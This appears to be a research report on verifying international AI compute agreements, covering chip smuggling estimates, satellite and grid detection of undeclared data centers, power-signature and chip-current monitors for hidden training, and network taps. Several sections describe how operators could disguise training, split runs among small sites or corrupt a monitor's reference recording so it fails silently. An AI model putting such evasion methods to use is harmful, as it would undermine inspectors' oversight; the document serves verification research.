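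Smuggling shows how many chips can evade controls that a major government is trying to enforce. Tavenner cites an unattributed estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the same two years is similar, at 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Those 466,000 chips would have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, because many were newer models.

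Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method starts from indictments and news investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were on their way to China. The two largest cases, which involve Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for most of that total. Epoch lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells.

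The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Both depend on guesses. The share of smuggling that is discovered could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and Epoch AI chose its central value of 25 percent partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud. Combining the methods gives an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a more than fivefold difference.

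Other estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated the number for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 chips for both years, or 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its black-market model from CNAS.

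Trade records offer a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that trade data are consistent with smugglers having sent more than $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

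At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, 660,000 H100-equivalents could do 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about four times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. That assumes someone brought the chips together, but many of the reported sales involved a few hundred or a few thousand. Smuggled chips might not be hidden from a future inspector, since selling them is legal inside China and China could declare them with its other chips if it joined an agreement. But the inspector could not use American sales records to check whether that declaration was complete.

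### Finding undeclared data centers from outside

If chips are missing from the records, an inspector can look for the buildings that house them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that suppliers' documents can reveal a project, because data centers need a lot of specialized equipment besides chips. News reports and social media posts can also reveal a construction site. Satellite and aerial photographs can then narrow the search, and inspectors can visit suspicious sites. The paper also suggests checking known data centers against their designs, as is done in nuclear inspections, to make sure they have no concealed rooms full of chips.

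Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a large site. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling towers or chillers on the roof or beside the building have to remove. This equipment is visible in ordinary satellite images, and infrared images can show the heat itself. A large site also needs a large grid connection, and its demand hardly changes between day and night. An inspector can buy satellite images without anyone's consent but needs the power company's cooperation to see its records.

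Epoch AI has used open sources to catalog the largest AI data centers. It finds candidates through public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details from building permits, company documents and satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the cataloged sites hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. A search of open sources could find a larger share, because Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm.

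Ownership is easier to trace than location. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies. It assigned 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound would be very generous, since it assumes that one owner holds all the untraced chips in one place.

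### The size at which a site becomes hard to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for detecting a data center at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. In Clymer's sample, the program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers.

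Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a threshold around there. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A building for 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. A site a tenth as powerful can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

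The next table adds what each site could compute in a year at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization.

| H100s | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Training compute in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

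For 1,000 H100s, the calculation is

1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

with 3.15 × 10⁷ being the number of seconds in a year. The site would draw little more than a megawatt. It would pass MIRI's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days and the European threshold in under ten months. The shipping container would also pass MIRI's threshold in under ten months, or in half that time with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization.

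Electricity records would not do much better at this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. Above 0.1 megawatts the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, counting only buildings labeled as data centers. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much electricity as the container. Even at 10 megawatts, a steady load might belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill.

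These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. An operator could put 10,000 H100s inside a large factory that already has cooling towers and a heavy power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be hard to hide. They also note that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

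Whether satellites are enough to catch a violation depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. A single site would need about 80,000 H100s to reach that in a year, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the site would need about 8,000 H100s, which is just below the size that Clymer's program could reliably detect. At 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP, satellite images are of little use, and inspectors have to rely on chip records and informants. An operator could also split a larger run among several small sites if the network between them allowed it.

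Searching for hidden sites gets easier if inspectors control the supply of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to find hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. Afterwards a hidden site can't grow, and its chips gradually wear out.

### The estimate that 99 percent of AI compute is declarable

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is more optimistic. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, make all AI research public and verify each other's compliance. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize a podcast in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed the plan. According to their summary, about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that states could declare, and a secret project running on smuggled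 chips could not keep up with the public projects. They also report that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

The summary does not show how it reached the 99 percent figure. The general idea is plausible, because AI chips are expensive and a few companies buy most of them. The five biggest owners hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute and would struggle to hide data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts. Public data do not establish the other 28 percentage points. Epoch AI could trace 78 percent of the stock to particular companies, and its catalog of confirmed sites covers a much smaller share. These gaps may reflect missing information more than hidden chips, but they are too wide to support a figure as precise as 99 percent.

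The available statistics also contain errors larger than the 1 percent in question. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips alone make up about 3 percent of the world stock, and its lowest estimate is more than 1 percent. Smuggled chips count against the 99 percent figure only if they are in small or secret sites, and nobody knows how many are.

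A state that meant to cheat could leave a large, declarable data center off its list. The inspector would then depend on satellites and informants to find it, and would have a reasonable chance of doing so if the site drew 100 megawatts.

Even if the 99 percent estimate is right, about 200,000 H100-equivalents are outside large sites. That would be enough for 200 sites of 1,000 H100s. Each site would be too small for satellites to find reliably, but could exceed the European threshold in a year. A treaty with a fixed limit on training compute could therefore fail.

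The AI Futures Project worries about a different danger, that a secret project might overtake the public ones. The figures support its view on that question. OpenAI alone had nearly nine times as much computing power in December 2025 as the missing 1 percent. The margin is thinner if Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is right, because 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI, the developer of Grok 4, had at the time. But a state would need several hundred megawatts to run all of those chips in one place, and a site of that size is hard to hide. How far a smaller hidden stock could threaten an agreement depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

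## What electrical power shows

A chip count gives an upper limit on the computation a cluster could have done. Power measurements can show how much of the time its chips were busy and, under some conditions, whether they were training. An inspector can measure power where a facility connects to the grid, at a rack or server inside it, or on the supply cable of a single chip. Measurements closer to the chip reveal more about the type of work but less about the size of the job, and they require more access.

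| Place of measurement | Size | Timing | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole facility | Rough ceiling on total computation | When large jobs start and stop | Large synchronized training, if the meter is fast and nothing smooths the load |
| Rack or server | Number of busy servers | When each server starts and stops | The same, unless equipment inside the rack smooths the load |
| Single chip | Nothing about the rest of the job | Start of training, within seconds | Training, inference or other work, in laboratory tests |

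### From energy to FLOP

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s. Its manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kW, but it never drew more than about 8.4 kW, even in a stress test. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, eight H100s do about 3.16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The energy for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore

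E = 10²⁶ × 8,400 ÷ (3.16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 74 GWh

Over 90 days, this is a steady load of 34 MW. Cooling and other equipment add to this load. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing equipment's share of a site's load at up to 90 percent, so a meter at the grid connection would record at least 82 GWh over the 90 days.

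The next table gives the energy before cooling for H100 servers drawing 8.4 kW.

| Size of run | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 8-bit numbers, 100% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.74 GWh | 0.15 GWh |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.4 GWh | 1.5 GWh |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 74 GWh | 15 GWh |

If a facility's H100s used only 5 GWh in a year, they almost certainly did not complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector has to know which chips are in the facility, because some newer servers need about half as much power for the same computing speed.

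A power record also shows when the chips were in use. The idle server drew 1.86 kW, less than a quarter of its maximum, so the servers in a facility with 100,000 H100s would go from about 23 MW to 105 MW when a job occupied all of them. If the record shows that the chips sat idle for 60 of 90 days, the inspector can leave those days out, which lowers the ceiling at 40 percent utilization from 3.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

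But the type of work can't be identified from the power record alone. Latif and colleagues measured a median of 7.9 kW while training a language model with 13 billion weights, and 8.0 kW during a stress test that multiplied matrices just to keep the chips busy. Energy is also a poor measure of how much training took place. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with the same number of passes through the data. One run used 123 kWh and the other 30 kWh, and they differed only in how many images the server processed at a time.

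### How much undeclared work an energy total can conceal

An inspector could check whether total energy use fits the permitted work an operator declares. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much extra work could go unnoticed under such a check. They measured an A100 and found that one operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of about 13.5.

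The paper's bound on hidden work, β, is a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period in its declared format. It is limited by the energy that an honest run might plausibly have used but didn't, and by the chip time that the declared work leaves free.

β = the smaller of (E₁ − E₀) ÷ (r × C) and (1 − h) × γ

Here E₁ and E₀ are the most and least energy the declared work could have used, including the chip's overhead. r is the least energy a hidden operation could use, and C is the number of operations the chip could do in the period. h is the share of that capacity the declared work takes up, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one.

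In the worst case, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes 42 percent of capacity. Hidden 8-bit work could run twice as fast in the remaining 58 percent, so β = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The operator could therefore hide more operations than the chip could do in 16-bit numbers over the whole period, while the energy total still looked honest. This is a cautious upper bound, since it assumes that everything favors the operator at once. In actual runs with matching energy totals, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity.

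The bound falls to 0.34 if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed and reruns the declared work on trusted hardware to learn how much power it should use. This recomputation requires the weights, and no available method can verify the clock speed. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. Further assumptions about the kind of work an operator would hide lower the bound to 0.059.

Even 5.9 percent of capacity leaves room for a lot of computation at a large site. For 100,000 H100s over 90 days, it comes to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over four times the European threshold. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and did not extend the formula to many chips.

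### Power records and undeclared sites

Electricity records can also help an inspector look for undeclared chips. The inspector can't identify a small AI cluster from the size of its load alone, because many ordinary businesses use as much power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, also considers how steady the load is. Most businesses use far less electricity at night, so their average demand is about half their peak. An AI cluster that trains around the clock has an average close to its peak.

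The smallest cluster in Parshall's study has 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Including cooling, it draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly average above 90 percent of their peak. If that share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to visit.

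Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms stole electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the total on customers' meters and cut the theft by over 80 percent. An operator who pays for electricity would leave no gap between the two figures, so inspectors would have to rely on how the load varies over time.

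That fails when the chips share a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall concludes that nobody could detect such clusters directly and estimates how many possible hosts inspectors would have to visit. In many scenarios, the number is close to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections carried out in the United States each year. A single large site has fewer possible hosts. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, and only around 50 American industrial sites use enough power to mask that. Parshall's chip count implies a utilization of about 80 percent. At 40 percent, the operator would need twice as many chips and twice the power.

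All of this depends on utilities cooperating, and in a treaty between rivals, the suspected state could control or pressure them. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that an operator can generate its own power.

Governments often lack facility-level figures. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures data center energy use. On November 27, 2026, it proposed an annual survey of American data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The EIA expects about 1,400 responses and is accepting comments until January 26, 2027. Its notice leaves open whether operators would have to respond.

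The 1 MW cutoff would include sites with about 1,000 H100s, which satellites can miss. But the EIA would publish only aggregate figures, so a foreign inspector could not use them to check a particular site. The inspector also could not tell from an annual total when a 90-day training run took place.

### Why training makes power swing

To learn what kind of work the chips are doing, an inspector needs to see how power changes from second to second. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then exchange results before starting the next step together. Computing takes much more power than exchanging data, as Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. The whole cluster's demand therefore rises and falls with each step, typically about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the drop for an H100 is about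 80 percent and happens within milliseconds.

During inference, separate groups of chips answer requests that arrive at different times. Chips draw a burst of power to process a prompt and less to generate the answer, but one group's burst usually coincides with another's lull. The total swing in power grows in proportion to the number of chips, N, when they swing together, but only with √N when they swing independently. If 10,000 chips each swing by 500 watts, the total swing is 5 MW if they are synchronized and around 50 kW if they are independent.

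In older measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud, training clusters' power use swung by up to 37.5 percent of their provisioned power (the amount set aside for them) within two seconds, and inference clusters' by no more than 9 percent. For a 50 MW cluster, those swings would be about 19 MW and 4.5 MW. Inference also followed a daily cycle, because people use chatbots less at night. According to Vercellino and colleagues' summary of the Azure study, training peaks came within about 3 percent of the power limit, while inference left 21 percent unused.

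Descriptions from 2026 fit this pattern at a larger scale. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes a facility's load changing in large steps every few seconds during training, and dropping steeply for tens of seconds when the cluster saves a copy of its progress. It finds that inference does not create similar patterns. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that training campuses now range from 300 MW to 10 GW, so a swing of even a few percent can be hundreds of megawatts at the largest sites.

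Detailed public measurements still come from small systems. Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power draw of H100s in up to 16 servers every tenth of a second during training, fine-tuning and inference. They used a model to calculate power curves for a whole facility, because large operators rarely publish theirs.

### Finding the training rhythm at a facility's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter for a whole facility could detect the training rhythm. They simulated a data center whose declared main job was inference. In half of the simulations, the main job was actually training. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background in every simulation.

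The frequency of power fluctuations in a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the method tracks it over time. It cuts five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for a path that stays on strong frequencies from frame to frame without large jumps. Training produces such a path, but inference spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies.

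With the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent, the method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs from five minutes of data. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 percent of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Customer meters in the United States usually report every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too slow.

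The researchers also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. Detection stayed at 95 percent or higher in 43 of 46 settings. Against the most effective disguise, the method detected training in only 27 percent of five-minute windows, but it caught 87 percent of runs after a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

These rates come entirely from simulated data. The model of training power draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real traces. The method also detects a regular rhythm whatever its cause, and permitted fine-tuning, small training runs and some other computations have similar rhythms. Because the rhythm does not show how large a run is, the method would be more useful under a ban on all training than under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. To estimate a run's size, the inspector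 has to go back to the energy total, with its wide margin.

### Batteries and filters that smooth the load

These swings are a problem for grid operators because supply and demand must balance at every moment, and sudden changes in a large load can damage generators. *EasyRider* reports that some recent data center projects were refused permission because of this risk. Engineers are therefore developing equipment that smooths the load, which also removes part of the signal an inspector would look for.

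*EasyRider* presents a power supply for individual racks that turns an 80 percent drop in the chips' power into a gradual change on the grid over tens of seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply with a built-in filter for the same purpose. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) explains that even without such devices, converters, energy storage and cooling equipment affect how a data center's load looks from the grid.

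Partly smoothing the power load may barely reduce detection of training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half of the swing at the training frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 percent or more lowered it to between 45 and 63 percent in the worst cases. They did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, but they expect that it would remove the swing from the facility's meter readings.

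The inspector could place a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both options are simple when one battery serves a whole building or a row of racks. If the smoothing happens inside each rack, as in *EasyRider*, the inspector needs meters inside the racks too. An operator can have a legitimate reason to install smoothing equipment, so an agreement would have to settle before construction where the meters go.

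Smoothing power draw with a battery barely changes total energy use, because the battery only shifts energy by seconds or minutes and loses a little of it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still use about 74 GWh under the same assumptions.

### Measuring the current of a single chip

The chip's own power cable carries the most detailed signal. Chips also report their power use to software, but the operator controls that software and could falsify the readings. The inspector's own probe avoids this problem.

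For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, then trained a classifier on them. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

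Training can be told apart from inference mainly by the weight update, when the chip briefly draws less power, probably because it has to wait for data from memory. Inference has no such step. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training. A classifier trained without examples of disguised training detected only 30 to 74 percent of the traces for the hardest disguise. They then trained it on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. Detection rose to between 48 and 88 percent for the hardest disguise and was at least 99 percent for each of the others. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent.

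A classifier like this needs examples of forbidden work, and an operator may disguise that work in a way nobody has anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the opposite approach, proposed by Scher and Thiergart, in which the inspector records what permitted work looks like and investigates anything that looks different.

The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop around the supply cable that picks up changes in the current. Kimpson attached it to one H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second, for 23.4 hours in total. The recordings covered the chip while it was idle and while it ran inference, training and non-AI work. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights.

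Kimpson's method divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 features that do not depend on the overall strength of the current. An algorithm called an isolation forest then scores how unusual each window is compared with a reference that contained only permitted work: the idle chip, the reading of prompts and the writing of answers. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in a separate recording of permitted work.

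This model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows, including training under five kinds of disguise, although it had no examples of training to learn from. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of inference windows and 0.1 percent of idle ones.

Kimpson also ran the method as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. The test recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within permitted inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor found all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

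Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time, however. The monitor covered less than half an hour of permitted inference. It raised no false alarms in that time, but a test that short is statistically consistent with a rate of up to six an hour. Even a much lower rate would matter across a large fleet.

### What happens when the reference is wrong

The method depends on an accurate reference, and Kimpson deliberately corrupted it in several ways. When the reference left out all idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. That error makes the monitor useless, but the inspector would notice it at once.

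Other mistakes produce no warning. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recording used to train the model on normal activity, but kept it in the recording used to set the threshold. Idle time then looked very unusual, which pushed the threshold up so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so it seemed to be working properly.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training briefly while the inspector records the reference. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to a threshold recording of about 28 minutes, and detection of one disguised training run fell from 100 percent to zero, again without alarms on permitted work. In another test, training made up 7 percent of the recording that defined normal work, and the monitor completely missed an undisguised fine-tuning run.

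Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. They should also test the monitor now and then by running known training on the chip. Such a test would have exposed the mistake with idle time, since that monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of added training, because the monitor still caught more than 99 percent of ordinary training and missed only the disguised run. The test therefore has to resemble the training an operator might hide, so inspectors need some examples of disguised training.

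### From one chip to a data center

The experiment shows that hidden training can leave a clear trace in a chip's supply current, but not that the method would work in a data center. Kimpson used one chip and a model with about 1/2,400 as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. Large runs spread each model over many chips that constantly exchange data, and nobody has tested how this affects each chip's current. The disguises were also fixed in advance, whereas a state could keep adjusting its disguises until they no longer triggered alarms.

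Permitted work is also much more varied in a real data center. A cloud company may serve hundreds of models, with a load that changes by the hour. The reference has to include every kind of permitted work, or the monitor will keep raising alarms. References may also go out of date. In a small additional test, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29 percent of permitted inference from other days. An alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration, and the monitor's alarm was on almost constantly during harmless non-AI work.

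Methods that learn from examples of training also have trouble with new conditions. Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published to the new recordings, which came from the same chip model but had a different sampling rate and covered different workloads. One classifier missed a disguised training run entirely, and the other caught it but also labeled all the permitted prompt reading as training.

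Fitting probes to a random sample of chips would not be enough, because an operator who could see the probes would train on the other chips. Covering every chip in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 100,000 probes, unless one probe can monitor a whole server, which Kimpson did not test. The probe also responds only to rapid changes in current, so it cannot measure total energy. To learn both the type of work and its possible size, an inspector would also need ordinary power meters.

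## What network traffic shows

The chips in a large training run exchange data over cables, where an inspector can measure or copy it without touching the chips.

Network engineers distinguish two kinds of data center traffic. North-south traffic passes between the building and the outside world, and includes users' questions, the model's answers and commands from staff. East-west traffic stays inside the building, moving between chips working on the same job and between the chips and the machines that store data.

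Internal traffic is far heavier than external traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, last updated April 2026) estimates both for a unit of 256 H100s, using speeds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own servers. When the unit serves a language model at full capacity, it produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token leaves in its own message of about 250 bytes, most of it overhead, so outgoing traffic totals 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The cables that connect the unit to others like it can carry 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s), over 250,000 times as much.

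### How much data training exchanges

At each step of ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model each calculate a gradient from their share of the data. A gradient has one number for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that weight needs. The copies then average their gradients so that they all make the same change. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that developers normally train a large model in one data center because this averaging happens at every step.

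For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient in 16-bit numbers takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Each copy has to send its own gradient and receive the average:

10¹² weights × 2 bytes × 2 = 4 TB per step per copy

By the 6ND rule, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on this model covers about 17 trillion tokens if every token uses all the weights. At 17 million tokens per step, the run takes a million steps, or one every 7.8 seconds for 90 days. Each copy of the model then exchanges an average of 4.1 Tb/s, more than 5,000 times the outside traffic of the 256-chip unit, which has roughly enough memory to train one copy.

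An agreement could use this by limiting connection speeds. At 25 Gb/s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows between separate clusters, a 4 TB exchange takes 21 minutes, and a million exchanges take 40 years. Inspectors could also cap the total speed of the cables leaving a building at what its customers need. Cankaya estimates that serving customers from 200,000 chips requires at least about 600 Gb/s. If two sites of that size shared the run over a 600 Gb/s connection, each exchange would take 53 seconds and the 90-day run would last about 20 months.

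A cap on network traffic at the edge of the building does not limit training that stays inside. To limit that training, an agreement would have to restrict the links between groups of chips. Researchers have proposed chips that block fast connections outside an approved group, but Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that current chips lack this function.

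### What volume and timing can show

An inspector can measure how much data crosses a link, and when, without recording the data itself. In ordinary training, copies of a model average their gradients at every step, which sends a large burst of data over the links between them. Copies that only serve users have no gradients to average, so they don't produce these bursts. Cankaya therefore considers large-scale training of this kind directly measurable on those links. It matters which links are measured, because inference also causes heavy traffic between chips when one copy of a model is spread over several of them.

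The bursts show when a run starts and stops and how many steps it takes. Their size roughly indicates how many weights the model has. An exchange of 4 TB suggests a trillion weights if the gradients use 16-bit numbers, or half a trillion if they use 32-bit ones. Estimating training compute from the number of weights is harder. The *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an openly documented training run that began in August 2026. The model is a mixture-of-experts with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Its copies have to average gradients for all 535 billion, so an inspector who didn't know the active share would overestimate the training compute 23-fold.

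As with power, a regular traffic pattern can come from other work, such as large scientific simulations. Reinforcement learning causes lighter traffic than ordinary training, so it is easier to miss.

Traffic between a site and the outside is a poor measure of how much computation the site does. Training within one site needs almost no outside traffic, so a site that claims to serve customers but sends out very little data would deserve a closer look. But the low traffic might have an innocent cause. If the operator sends each answer in a single message, it avoids most of the overhead and a token takes up only a few bytes. If its own staff use the model inside the building, the answers may never leave. Traffic also depends on the type of model. In Cankaya's experiments, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as a language model.

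The inspector needs evidence about the content of the traffic to find out which model is running, or whether a training run is the one the operator declared. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper from MIRI, that totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to prevent secret AI development. They would also give little help with rules about how people may use a model. The paper therefore calls for evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass. This standard is much stricter than a cap on training compute requires, and much of the difficulty of network verification comes from trying to meet it.

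### How a network tap works

A network tap copies the traffic on a link. Cankaya proposes taps that record hashes and times, much like the scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

The tap hashes the content of each message and signs the record so that nobody can alter it. The inspector receives the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the content. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching content into a secured group of computers. The computers check the content against the hash and the operator's declaration, which can involve re-running the sampled work, and give the inspector only the result.

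The tap has to separate a message's content from its headers, which contain delivery information. Headers often include random values that computers do not normally keep, so nobody could reproduce a hash of the whole message later. The inspector could store the headers instead, but that would roughly triple the storage needed.

Taps can be passive or active. A passive tap is a piece of glass that diverts 5 or 10 percent of the light in an optical fiber and lets the rest continue without delay. An active tap receives each message and sends it on again. The delay would be a problem between chips but hardly matters for outside traffic, because a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. An active tap can also smooth the timing of messages and rewrite their headers, which an operator could otherwise use to send hidden signals.

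An operator worried that the tap itself leaks secrets can put its own passive tap on the cable to the inspector, recalculate the hashes and confirm that the cable carries nothing else. Neither side then has to trust chips made by the other. Similar recording equipment is already used in finance, where traders have reasons to hide their activity from regulators. The German stock exchange has dozens of such devices.

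### Where taps can go and what they cost

Data center networks have several levels. Chips connect within a server or rack, racks connect to form larger units, and these units connect to each other and to the outside. A tap at one level records traffic that crosses that level but misses traffic that stays below it. The table gives Cankaya's estimates for three locations.

| Location | What passes through | What the tap records | Equipment cost as a share of the site |
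|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Questions, answers and commands | Hashes of everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, and models when chips load or save them | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

A site with 200,000 chips has at least 600 Gb/s of outside traffic, but Cankaya's estimate for recording it at the edge of the building allows for 100 times as much as a safety margin. Recording that 60 Tb/s would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of about $885,000. By comparison, Colossus 1 cost about $9.3 billion for 200,000 chips.

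Recording everything on the links between chips would take an impossible amount of storage. Instead, a passive tap on every link feeds an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. A 0.01 percent sample produces about 20 Gb/s for each 256-chip unit, a rate that one programmable chip can process. The equipment costs about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's $12 million price. Tapping closer to the chips can cost up to 1.5 percent of that price, partly because the operator may have to replace optical parts that leave too little light to divert.

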